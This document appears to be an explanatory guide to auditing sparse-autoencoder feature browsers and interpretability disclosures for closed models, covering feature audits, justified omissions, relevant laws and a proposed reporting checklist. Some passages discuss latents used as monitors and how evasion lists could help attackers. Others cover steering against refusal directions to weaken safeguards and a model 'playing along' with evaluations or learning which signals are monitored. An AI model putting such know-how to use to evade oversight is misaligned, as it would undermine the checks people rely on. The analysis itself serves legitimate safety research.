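OpenAI's viewer covers its dictionaries for GPT-4 and GPT-2 small. As Willison reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a note on the viewer says only 65,536 features are available, about 0.4% of the GPT-4 dictionary. The number is exactly 2<sup>16</sup>, which suggests OpenAI took a block of latents rather than picking them by hand, but the note doesn't explain the choice. The text the viewer shows comes from a version of The Pile without several copyrighted collections, not from OpenAI's own training data.

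The viewer's random button may be the most useful thing on any of these sites. When Willison tried the viewer, the most interesting feature he found, number 5140, seemed to mix three unrelated subjects: divine approval, patients telling doctors what medicines they take, and reports to the Admiralty. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledges that many features activate with no clear pattern, but doesn't say how many. A reader could press the button 50 times, judge whether each feature has a clear pattern, and estimate the share that don't to within about 13 percentage points. The estimate would cover only the features in the viewer, and it assumes that the button picks at random.

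### What reading the examples can catch

A few minutes spent reading a feature's examples can correct the impression its label gives. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature is labeled "treacherous turns", a phrase AI safety researchers use for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to betray people. The five snippets that Templeton and colleagues print for it don't mention AI. They include a bait-and-switch by a company buying another, a platform that brings in ads once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who goes back on a promise. The appendix describes the feature better, as being about people who expose their true goals after a triggering event. The feature could still be relevant to AI, but "Claude has a feature for treacherous turns" sounds much more alarming than the examples do.

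In a milder case, OpenAI's announcement describes one GPT-4 feature as responding to phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. Four of the five snippets fit, but the fifth reads "What perfection! Not the slightest blurring." The feature may respond to the idea of perfection in general, whether or not something achieves it.

### How to audit a feature

To go beyond a first impression, a reader needs a procedure that could give an unwelcome answer:

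1. Write down what the label predicts before opening the page. Include a few borderline cases and decide whether each one counts.
2. Copy about ten examples from each band of activation, hide the strengths, and shuffle them. Mix in some examples from an unrelated feature, to see how often you find a match that isn't there.
3. Mark each example as a match or not, then put them back into their bands and count.
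4. Look for clear matches in the lowest band, and for nearby features that might respond to the same text more strongly.
5. Record the counts, the examples that were hard to judge, and the date. Save a copy of the page too, because a developer can change it or take it down.

Here is an invented result:

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Share of all activations | Matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
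| 80–100% | 1% | 10 |
| 60–80% | 2% | 9 |
| 40–60% | 5% | 8 |
| 20–40% | 12% | 5 |
| 0–20% | 80% | 2 |

The reader found 34 matches in 50 examples, or 68%. But this gives every band equal weight, even though most activations are weak. To estimate specificity, the share of all activations on which the concept is present, the reader should weight each band by how common it is. If $w_b$ is the share of activations in band $b$, and $m_b$ of the $n_b$ examples from that band match, then

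$$\text{specificity} \approx \sum_b w_b\,\frac{m_b}{n_b} = 0.010 + 0.018 + 0.040 + 0.060 + 0.160 \approx 29\%$$

The 68% comes from a sample that heavily overrepresents strong activations. If a page doesn't give the share of activations in each band, it is better to report the bands separately than to average them. Reading more examples from the bottom band also helps, because that band has the most influence on the estimate. With only two matches out of ten, the true rate there could easily be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

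The two companies' browsers aren't directly comparable for weak activations. OpenAI's dictionaries keep only the strongest latents on each token, and Gao and colleagues note that this effectively sets small activations to zero. Many of the weak examples that would count against a Claude feature would therefore never appear for a GPT-4 feature.

### The "AI risk" feature

Aaron Scher did a quick version of this audit and described it in the comments on *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), Stephen Casper's LessWrong review of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Scher looked at a feature described as representing an advanced AI that causes unintended harm or escapes control and threatens humanity. If activation strength tracked relevance, the strongest examples would be closely related to AI risk and the weakest only slightly.

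Scher found this pattern was weak. At least some examples in the lowest band seemed highly relevant, including one with the lines "It's what they're programmed to do" and "Destroy all technology other than their own". Scher said he had cherry-picked this example and hadn't read the paper deeply.

A single example shows that a weak activation can accompany relevant text, but Scher gave no counts to show how often this happens. The example is also debatable. Machines that do what their makers programmed them to do are arguably neither out of control nor causing *unintended* harm, and the snippet mentions a threat to technology, not to humanity. Under a strict reading of the description, a weak activation might be about right. It therefore helps to decide how to treat borderline cases before reading.

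The dictionary may also have split the concept between several latents. The appendix lists separate features for intelligent machines that people can't control, a sentient AI that revolts against humanity, and malicious self-aware AI. The same snippet might strongly activate one of those. Scher doesn't mention checking them in the comment, and the browser might not have made that check easy.

Scher's worry is still a good one, because a developer might want to use such a feature as an alarm. If the latent in the invented table activated 100,000 times, about 28,800 of those activations would be real matches. An alarm that ignored everything below 20% of the maximum would go off 20,000 times and catch 12,800 of the matches, or 44%. An alarm that went off at any activation would catch them all, but 71% of its alarms would be false. Scher thought zero looked like the only reasonable threshold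 for the AI risk feature. That would make sense if missing a real case is much worse than investigating a false one, but the false alarms could be overwhelming.

### What a browser can't show

An alarm that goes off at any activation would still miss relevant text on which the latent is inactive. Scher's finding makes such misses more plausible, since some relevant text seems to produce activations close to zero. But a page of activating examples can't reveal them.

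Gao and colleagues give an example of the resulting "illusion" of interpretability. One latent activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Someone who reads only the activating text could label it "stop", and every example would fit. To find out that the label is too broad, they would need to try "stop" in other phrases and see that the latent doesn't activate. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Readers can't run this test on the Claude 3 Sonnet pages or in OpenAI's viewer, because neither lets them submit their own sentences. Anthropic's researchers could run it internally, and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper credits four people with building tools that show which features are active on a prompt.

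The choice of text can also hide what a feature does. The Claude 3 Sonnet pages contain no chats with Claude. One feature's examples are mostly scripted dialogue, such as a job interview, a talk-show host and a character in a game, so someone who had only the browser would probably label it "scripts and interviews". In chats, however, the feature is active on a wide variety of prompts, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that it plays an important role in Claude's persona as an assistant. When they set the feature to −2 times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model claimed to be a person.

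Readers can't run that experiment themselves, because Anthropic's steering tool is internal and the public pages for Claude 3 Sonnet have no equivalent. The one-layer model's browser shows each latent's effect on the next token, which is helpful, but readers can infer little from it about what would happen over a whole reply.

Other evidence is missing because its content is unpleasant. When someone asks how to make methamphetamine and Claude's answer begins with "I", one feature contributes more than any other to the next word being "cannot". Templeton and colleagues describe it as a general feature for harm, but don't link to its examples because of their "rather unpleasant content". Readers therefore have to trust the label of the feature that seems to matter most to this refusal. The appendix lists what may be the same feature and includes the sexual exploitation of minors in its description,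 which would make withholding the examples understandable. The team did publish examples, with a warning, for some other offensive features, including ones for racist slurs.

### Tools for open models

Readers can do much more with open-weight models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs, developed by members of its fellowship programme with an outside group, Decode Research. Users can trace their own prompts, change the value of a feature, and see how the output changes. They can do the tracing in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a site that hosts dictionaries and graphs. Anthropic demonstrated the tools on small models from Google and Meta, and also posted some graphs that it hadn't yet analysed. These are useful practice because readers have no published interpretation to guide them.

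Neuronpedia lists dictionaries for several Llama models and for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. It also hosts OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one of which has 131,072 latents. Where Neuronpedia lets readers search with their own text, a reader who suspects that a label is too broad can test it in a minute by typing a counterexample. Neuronpedia says this search isn't enabled for an older set of GPT-2 dictionaries, *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, and invites users to request it. OpenAI released its GPT-2 dictionaries themselves, so a reader with some programming experience could run the test without Neuronpedia. For GPT-4, OpenAI released only the visualizations.

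Testing labels in a public browser can show how often convincing ones fail when people try their own text. This doesn't check any label on Claude or GPT-4, but the failure rate is a reasonable guide to how much to trust labels that nobody outside the company can test.

### Whether a browser can replace published statistics

A browser supplements the statistics but can't replace them. Someone could read all 65,536 pages in OpenAI's viewer without learning that running GPT-4 on the dictionary's reconstruction lowers its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also couldn't tell how many concepts the dictionary lacks, because the viewer only has pages for latents that are in the dictionary.

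Statistics can't replace a browser either. A high average interpretability score wouldn't have shown that the "treacherous turns" examples were about companies and prosecutors. Developers could make both more useful by showing each latent's score on its browser page. Readers could then look up some latents that scored 0.6 and decide whether labels that accurate are good enough.

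## Decide which omissions are justified

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave things out. Templeton and colleagues say Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They say this affected some of their decisions, such as not reporting the model's size, leaving units off certain plots and using a simplified tokenizer.

This statement is better than silence, but it doesn't link each omitted item to a reason, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic withheld the model's size for safety or commercial reasons. The words "such as" also leave the list open. For example, the paper doesn't report downstream loss, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic withheld it, never measured it, or measured it but didn't think it worth including.

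For more on safety, the paper refers readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains that Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research (work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general) because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The post puts mechanistic interpretability in a different category, "alignment science", and contains no rule about which interpretability results to withhold. It could explain why Anthropic might withhold a better training method, but not why a plot has no units.

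OpenAI gave similar reasons for leaving GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset out of its 2023 technical report on the model. Google DeepMind largely avoided the issue in its negative-results study by using Gemma 2, an open-weight model.

### Trade secrets

A competitor that knew a model's width (the number of dimensions in its residual stream) and its number of layers could estimate what the model costs to run and copy design choices that took expensive experiments to find. This is a legitimate reason to keep both numbers secret, along with several technical statistics that reveal the width indirectly.

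A decoder direction is a list of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the width, so publishing even one direction gives the width away. Reconstruction error can do so too. Before training their dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues rescaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length was $D$. If the average activation is close to zero, the squared error $E$ is then

$$E \approx (1 - \text{variance explained}) \times D$$

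Suppose a developer reports that its dictionary explains 65% of the variance and has a squared error of 2,800. Anyone can divide 2,800 by 0.35 and get a width of about 8,000. Training compute leaks the same secret. A sparse autoencoder with $F$ latents has about $2DF$ weights, and training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training on $N$ tokens therefore takes about

$$C \approx 12\,D F N$$

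operations. Readers who know $C$, $F$ and $N$ can solve for $D$. Even a chart of how similar the decoder directions are to each other could give a rough answer, since the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A typical value of 0.01 would suggest a width of around 10,000.

Anthropic had a good reason to remove units from plots of loss or compute, but that reason doesn't apply to variance explained, which is a ratio, or to the number of prompts the researchers tried.

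Secrets also lose value over time. Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, yet the 2026 arXiv version of the paper by Templeton and colleagues repeats the original statement word for word. The model's size could still be sensitive, since newer models may share parts of the old design. Readers would accept that more easily if the later version stated that someone had checked whether the size was still sensitive.

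### Misuse of feature directions

If a direction in a model's activations contributes to refusing harmful requests, someone who could steer the model against that direction might weaken its safeguards. This is a strong reason not to publish such directions for an open-weight model, but a weaker one for a closed model, because outsiders can't change its activations. The danger would increase if someone stole the weights, though the thief could also attack the safeguards in other ways.

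A developer has a better case for withholding details when it uses latents to monitor live conversations. A list of harmful messages that failed to activate the monitor would help people write more of them, so the developer could reasonably keep the list private. It could still publish the monitor's overall sensitivity. Readers who know that a monitor misses 30% of harmful messages won't assume that it catches everything, and they can't use that figure to work out how to write a message it will miss.

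The risk of helping attackers also doesn't justify withholding the results of steering experiments. An attacker who doesn't have the feature directions can't use the share of prompts on which steering a feature changed the output, or the result for a random direction.

### Personal and copyrighted text

A feature's activating examples can include private details from the training data or long passages from books. If the text comes from users' conversations, publishing even short snippets could be a serious breach of privacy.

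Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this problem by showing text from public research collections, and OpenAI also left out several copyrighted ones. Public text can still contain personal information, so it should be filtered. It can also misrepresent a feature that matters mainly in chats, such as the one that seems to be part of Claude's persona. A developer could fill that gap with chats its staff wrote for the purpose or with a public collection of conversations.

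When a developer can't show the text at all, it can still report how well the label fits. For the harm feature whose unpleasant examples Anthropic withheld, two people could grade 100 randomly chosen examples against the label and publish only the number that matched. If 90 matched, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate would be about 83% to 94%.

### The integrity of evaluations

If a developer publishes its test prompts, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which could then do well because it has seen the test. This matters particularly for tests of honesty. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic hopes that interpretability can one day detect a model that is only "playing along" with its tests, including ones that tempt it to misbehave. Such a test is much less useful if the model recognizes it. More speculatively, a developer might also worry that a later model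 could learn from a paper which of its internal signals researchers monitor.

These concerns apply to the exact prompts and perhaps to the signals, but not to the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them, or how many worked. A developer can also release a few randomly chosen prompts and stop using them, then publish the rest once it has a new set.

### Speeding up capabilities

An interpretability team might discover why a model learns something inefficiently, and publishing that finding could show competitors how to train a better model. In its post, Anthropic counts research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, so it could withhold such a finding without contradicting the post, even if the finding came from its interpretability team.

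This argument is much harder to apply to failures. Anthropic has described how Haiku adds two-digit numbers and plans rhymes. If those explanations were safe to publish, a count of the prompts on which circuit tracing failed probably is too. Reporting how much of a model the dictionary misses would also do little to help a competitor build a better model.

This justification is also the easiest to abuse, because outsiders can't check a prediction about what would speed up someone else's research. A developer that withholds a result for this reason should at least describe what kind of result it is.

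### Which items are sensitive

This table gives rough judgments for a closed model. A dash means that the ground gives little or no reason to withhold the item.

| Item | Trade secrets | Misuse | Private text | Evaluations | Capabilities | Form to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-latent share, with the sample size | – | – | – | – | – | The exact figure |
| L0 | – | – | – | – | – | The exact figure |
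| Variance explained or normalized error | – | – | – | – | – | The exact figure |
| Compute-equivalent loss | – | – | – | – | – | The exact figure |
| Distribution of interpretability scores | – | – | – | – | – | All the scores, without the text |
| Number of prompts tried, and share that worked | – | – | – | – | – | The exact figures |
| Absolute loss, error or training compute | Strong | – | – | – | Some | A ratio to a stated baseline |
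| Activating text | Some | Some | Strong | – | – | Public text, or counts of matches |
| Test prompts | – | Some | Some | Strong | – | The number, the selection rule and a random sample |
| Decoder directions | Strong | Some | – | Some | Some | Steering results, with controls |
| Raw activations | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some | Summary statistics |
| Model weights | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | Results from a supervised outside test |

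Readers most need the figures in the first six rows, and none of the five grounds gives a developer much reason to withhold them. The sensitive rows mostly cover what a reader would use to rerun the research. A developer can therefore keep its model closed and still publish most of the evidence about how well its methods work.

Some of these judgments depend on what the material contains. A set of scores is harmless, but the written explanations that go with them might quote private text or describe a monitor. Conversely, some activating text is harmless enough to publish immediately.

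### How to publish a safer form

Ratios work well because they cancel the units that would reveal confidential information. Instead of reporting the absolute loss for three dictionaries, a developer could set the smallest dictionary's loss to 1.00 and report the others as, say, 0.91 and 0.84. Readers would see how much each increase in size helped. The baseline has to be sensible, because a ratio can still mislead. The loss-recovered figure for GPT-4's dictionary was also a ratio, and it greatly overstated the dictionary's quality.

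A developer can use a range when an exact ratio would reveal too much. Readers want to know whether L0 is small compared with the model's width, but a developer that reports an L0 of 300 and says this is 3% of the width reveals that the width is 10,000. If it says "less than 10% of the width" instead, readers can tell almost as well that L0 is small, but can work out only that the width is more than 3,000. Similarly, a developer can describe a layer as "about halfway through the model" without giving the number of layers. The range should still be narrow enough to be useful. Anthropic's "at least 65%" was too wide for comparing its three dictionaries.

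The third option is to rerun the measurement on public text. Suppose a developer normally measures variance explained on private conversations. It could publish the result for a named public set and add that the private result was two percentage points lower. Readers would then have a clearly defined figure and some idea of whether it applies to real use.

Two figures that are harmless alone can be revealing together, as in the examples of reconstruction error and L0. Before publishing, a developer could ask a colleague who doesn't know the model's width to try to work it out from the draft and the company's earlier papers. If the colleague fails, the company has less reason to cut anything else.

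### What the law requires

Lawmakers have already had to decide when AI developers may withhold information and what they must do in return. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

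Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The permitted grounds only partly match the five above. Trade secrets are on the list, misuse would usually come under public safety, and privacy and copyright could come under other laws. Protecting evaluations or slowing capabilities research would have to qualify as public safety, which might be hard to justify for an ordinary test set.

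Martinez (2025) points out that the law does not make clear which justifications are sufficient or how much a developer may redact. The law mentions only the developer's own trade secrets, so a company might have to argue that some other law requires it to protect a supplier's. That could matter for activating text if a developer licensed its training data under a confidential contract. Two months after the law passed, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets.

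The EU handles confidentiality differently, mainly by giving regulators more information than the public. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under the chapter's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office doesn't see only examples the company chose.

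The public may get a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain.

The strictest rules about explaining redactions apply when the European Commission is considering a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each piece of information it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

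| | California's SB 53 | EU code, public summary | EU fining proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Sensitive commercial information, effectiveness of safety and security measures | Business secrets and other confidential information |
| Duty to explain | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | None stated in the measure on public summaries | Yes, for each redaction, if the Commission asks |
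| Who has the full version | The developer, for five years | The AI Office, subject to national security laws | The Commission |

### Whether these rules reach interpretability papers

Neither California's redaction rules nor the EU code's confidentiality terms cover an ordinary interpretability paper. California's rules, which are in SB 53, apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law's transparency section. A research paper on a company's website isn't one of those, so Anthropic could leave the units off a plot without explaining why. The EU code's terms are similarly limited to the safety framework and model report.

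These rules could cover an interpretability result if a developer used it to argue that a model is safe. For example, a developer's risk assessment might rely on having found no sign of a hidden goal in the model's activations. In California, a large developer would have to summarize the assessment and its results, and describe and justify any redactions in the published document. But because the law requires only summaries, the developer could leave out the number of prompts it tried and say that it had summarized the work rather than redacted it.

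In the EU, a company that has signed the code would have to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk and explain how it ran and scored the tests. This would probably include the interpretability result if the company treated it as a model evaluation. Under the code, evaluation teams, including independent external ones, should also have access to activations where appropriate. In formal evaluations under the AI Act, the Commission can also ask to inspect and change a model's internal state while it runs, which is roughly what a steering experiment requires. The public would still see only what the company put in its summary.

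Another part of SB 53 may apply more broadly, because it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, even outside the required documents. It might therefore cover a blog post claiming that interpretability had ruled out a dangerous goal if the developer had hidden a high failure rate. However, the law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition also wouldn't cover claims unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as one about the Golden Gate Bridge.

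### A rule for authors and readers

The laws suggest a reasonable standard even where they don't apply. An omission is justified when the developer states the reason, the reason applies to the specific item withheld, and no safer version of that item would give readers what they need.

Courts use a similar test. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 competition case in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". The party seeking disclosure was backed by state power, so it made sense to require a justification for disclosure. A research paper is different because the developer chose to make the claim, and can make a weaker one if it can't support a strong one without revealing a secret.

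Anthropic's three stated omissions do fairly well under this rule:

- **Model size.** Competition is a good reason to withhold the exact width. The paper could still have said that L0 was below some percentage of it.
- **Units on plots.** Competition is again a good reason where the units would reveal the width. Relative units would usually have been enough for readers.
- **The real tokenizer.** This may reveal something about the model's design, but the statement doesn't explain what. The cost to readers is probably small, unless a claim depends on exactly which token activates a feature.

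The omission of the downstream loss fails at the first step because the paper gives no reason for it. If Anthropic never measured the loss, the paper should have said so. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry in a list of omissions and is more informative than a blank.

A developer can properly explain an omission in a few sentences, such as "We withhold the model's width because competitors could use it to estimate our costs. L0 is less than 10% of the width. We will review this decision when we retire the model." If even the reason is sensitive, as it might be for a latent in a live monitor, the developer can follow California's approach and explain as much as it safely can. It could then give the full reason to an outside reviewer, who could publicly confirm that the omission was necessary.

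A justified omission isn't evidence in the developer's favour. A company with a good reason for hiding a test set has behaved properly, but outsiders still don't know whether the test was sound.

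## Draw up the minimum disclosure list

After deciding what to keep secret, a developer still has to decide what to publish. Other fields use reporting standards for this, which list what every paper of a certain kind must contain. Their experience suggests that writing a sensible list is fairly easy, but getting people to follow it is much harder.

### What happened to MIAME

Biologists use microarrays to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. As with sparse autoencoders, one experiment produces far more results than a paper can print. Brazma (2001) complained that microarrays didn't measure gene activity in objective units, and that most results were relative to a reference that was rarely standardized. Authors typically put the data on their own websites in various formats, if they made it accessible at all.

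The proposed solution was MIAME, short for Minimum Information About Microarray Experiment. NCBI's *GEO and MIAME* gives its six most important elements:

- the raw data
- the processed data behind the conclusions
- essential facts about the samples, such as tissue, age and dose
- the experimental design, including which samples were repeats
- what each part of the array measures
- the laboratory and data-processing methods

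Journals adopted MIAME quickly. In 2002 the society behind it persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of drug-safety testing. Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, reported that most scientific journals had made it a condition of publication and that other fields had copied it.

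The effect on the papers was less impressive. For *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009), two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006, several years after the journal published MIAME. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They couldn't reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data weren't available. Most of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing. MIAME was supposed to prevent both problems. It may still have helped, but the study had no older articles for comparison, so it doesn't show whether MIAME made a difference.

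Weak enforcement was probably part of the reason. Oliver (2003), *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that one genomics journal would require MIAME but would be "less strict" about sending data to a central repository. A year later, members of the society behind MIAME asked journals to make such deposits a condition of publication (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004, *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*). The problem persisted. For *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women*, researchers found ten earlier studies that they could have combined with their own, but raw data for only two.

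Compliance looks better where an archive scores each dataset. *NeuroTransDB* reports that, as of December 2014, the public archive ArrayExpress had scored most of its Alzheimer's experiments around 4 out of 5. These scores cover only deposited data, so they leave out the worst cases.

MIAME also leaves room for selective reporting. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* points out that MIAME requires authors to explain how they processed and filtered their data but doesn't recommend which results they should present. Someone could follow it and still print only the most attractive genes. A list for interpretability papers therefore has to require authors to state the rule they used to choose examples.

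### CONSORT, STREAM and the machine-learning checklists

CONSORT, the standard for reports of randomized clinical trials, deals with selection more directly. Authors have to name the outcomes they planned to measure, disclose any later changes, and account for participants who dropped out. But a journal can endorse CONSORT without checking that authors follow it. The COMPare project examined trial reports in leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT. It found that many reports had dropped outcomes from the trial's original plan or added new ones without telling readers.

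Machine learning has its own checklists. Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a leading conference, answer questions on topics such as limitations, code and statistical uncertainty. REFORMS is for scientists who use machine learning to study something else, such as disease, and aims to prevent errors like letting test data leak into training. Neither was designed for researchers who choose fifty latents to report from millions, and a conference checklist doesn't apply to a paper that a developer posts on its own site.

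STREAM is closer to what interpretability needs, because it covers claims that AI developers make about their own models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it after finding that developers often left basic details out of their reports on dangerous capabilities. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

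- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how the developer built and graded the test
- how the developer got the model to perform at its best
- the results, with their uncertainty
- a baseline, such as the scores of human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

A developer can withhold a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent third party and publishes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and sample answers, and stress that STREAM rates the reporting, not the quality of the test.

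It is too early to say whether STREAM works. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the results are only a baseline. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The reports were also uneven across tests. OpenAI's, for example, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

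Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter. In the first, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although on one of them the experts had taken a harder version. In the second, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which a model has to find all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader who saw only the 59% scores would have thought o3 was no better than o1.

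### Proposals for interpretability

Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to develop shared guidelines and revise them as they learn. They offer some early examples, including these:

| Common mistake | What authors should do instead |
|---|---|
| Showing only favourable examples | Test on random or complete sets of data and report the negative cases |
| Skipping basic checks | Run the method on a null baseline, such as a random model, and confirm that it does worse |
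| Assuming that a feature activates whenever its concept appears | Measure how often it does |
| Relying on one dictionary | Train several with different random seeds and check that the feature reappears |
| Explaining a behaviour by one pathway when others can take over | Switch off different combinations of components |

They also describe an imaginary audit that shows why a paper should state exactly what it measured. A hospital's model labels patients as urgent or non-urgent. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible, because restoring those components' normal activations raises the probability of "urgent". The auditors recalculate the effect using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $z_u$, $z_n$ and $z_o$ are the logits for "urgent", "non-urgent" and everything else, then

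$$p(\text{urgent}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_n} + e^{z_o}} \qquad\qquad \Delta\ell = z_u - z_n$$

Here are some invented numbers:

| | $z_u$ | $z_n$ | $z_o$ | Probability of "urgent" | $\Delta\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 21% | 0 |
| After | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 39% | −0.2 |

The probability of "urgent" nearly doubles, but only because the model has become less likely to output something irrelevant. "Non-urgent" is now slightly more probable than "urgent". The auditors in the example conclude that the hospital can't rely on the study, even though they reproduced its main plots.

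Lin and Liu propose a narrower rule for papers that make causal claims. Authors would have to:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

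For sparse autoencoders, Lin and Liu name four assumptions: the dictionary has found the directions the model uses, its features don't break down into simpler ones, each feature stands for one concept, and no causally relevant feature is missing. They want NeurIPS and similar conferences to add these requirements to their checklists.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations in general, covers some of what these two leave out. It would have developers disclose whether they had tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and explain how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. When they withhold details, they would also explain how they weigh transparency against security, privacy and the risk of misuse.

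### The twelve items

The list below is new. It draws on these standards and on the problems with interpretability papers on closed models, and no developer or standards body has adopted it. The last column uses short names for the four kinds of claim: existence, prevalence (most features are interpretable), completeness (the dictionary captures most of what the model does) and causation.

| Item | Question it answers | Form to publish | Claims that need it |
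|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | What is the paper claiming? | One sentence for each main claim, with its type | All |
| 2. Sampling frame and selection rule | Where did the examples come from? | The number of candidates, the rule, and how many the authors rejected | All |
| 3. Dictionary size, dead share and L0 | How large and how sparse is the dictionary? | Exact figures, with the number of tokens tested | Prevalence, completeness |
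| 4. Variance explained, by layer | How well does it reconstruct the activations? | A percentage for each layer studied, on named public text | Completeness |
| 5. Compute-equivalent downstream loss | How much worse is the model when it runs on the reconstruction? | A share of the original training compute, with the basis for the estimate | Completeness |
| 6. Interpretability scores, with a null baseline | How many latents have accurate labels? | Every score from a random sample, and the same for a random model or dictionary | Prevalence |
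| 7. Sensitivity, with specificity and coverage | What does the feature or dictionary miss? | Percentages, on text and concepts chosen in advance | Existence, completeness, and any claim that something is absent |
| 8. Steering strength, hit rate and controls | Does changing the latent reliably change the output? | The strength, the number of prompts, and results for each control | Causation, if based on steering |
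| 9. Circuit-tracing success rate | How often does the method explain an answer? | Successes out of all prompts tried, with the criterion for success | Any claim based on an attribution graph |
| 10. Runs and negative results | What else did the team try? | A dated log, or at least the counts | All |
| 11. Causal assumptions | What must be true for the explanation to hold? | A numbered list, with a test or possible counter-evidence for each | Causation |
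| 12. Omissions | What is missing, and why? | A reason for each item, and the safest useful substitute | All |

A paper that claims only that a certain feature exists needs to disclose five of the twelve items (1, 2, 7, 10 and 12). The journal that Oliver edited made a similar exception to MIAME. Authors didn't have to follow it if they used a microarray only to pick out one or a few genes, then confirmed the choice by studying those genes in much more depth.

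Every item needs an entry, even if it is only "not measured", "not applicable" or "withheld". When a developer withholds an important figure, it can have an independent reviewer confirm what the figure supports, as under STREAM.

### A completed specimen

Larch 2 is an invented chat model whose developer has trained sparse autoencoders on it. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Disclosure for Larch 2 |
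|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | **Prevalence:** most live latents have accurate labels. **Causation:** the "apology" latent makes Larch 2 more likely to apologize. We make no claim that the dictionary captures most of the model. |
| 2. Sampling frame and selection rule | For prevalence, we drew 500 of the 4 million live latents at random, using a seed announced in advance. For causation, we searched with prompts, read the examples for 40 latents, steered with 6, and chose 1. |
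| 3. Dictionary size, dead share and L0 | 5 million latents, of which 20% never activated on 100 million tokens of public text. L0 is 120, which is less than 5% of the model's width. |
| 4. Variance explained, by layer | 81% a quarter of the way through the model, 76% halfway and 70% three-quarters of the way. All other results use the halfway dictionary. On public chats, it explains 71%. |
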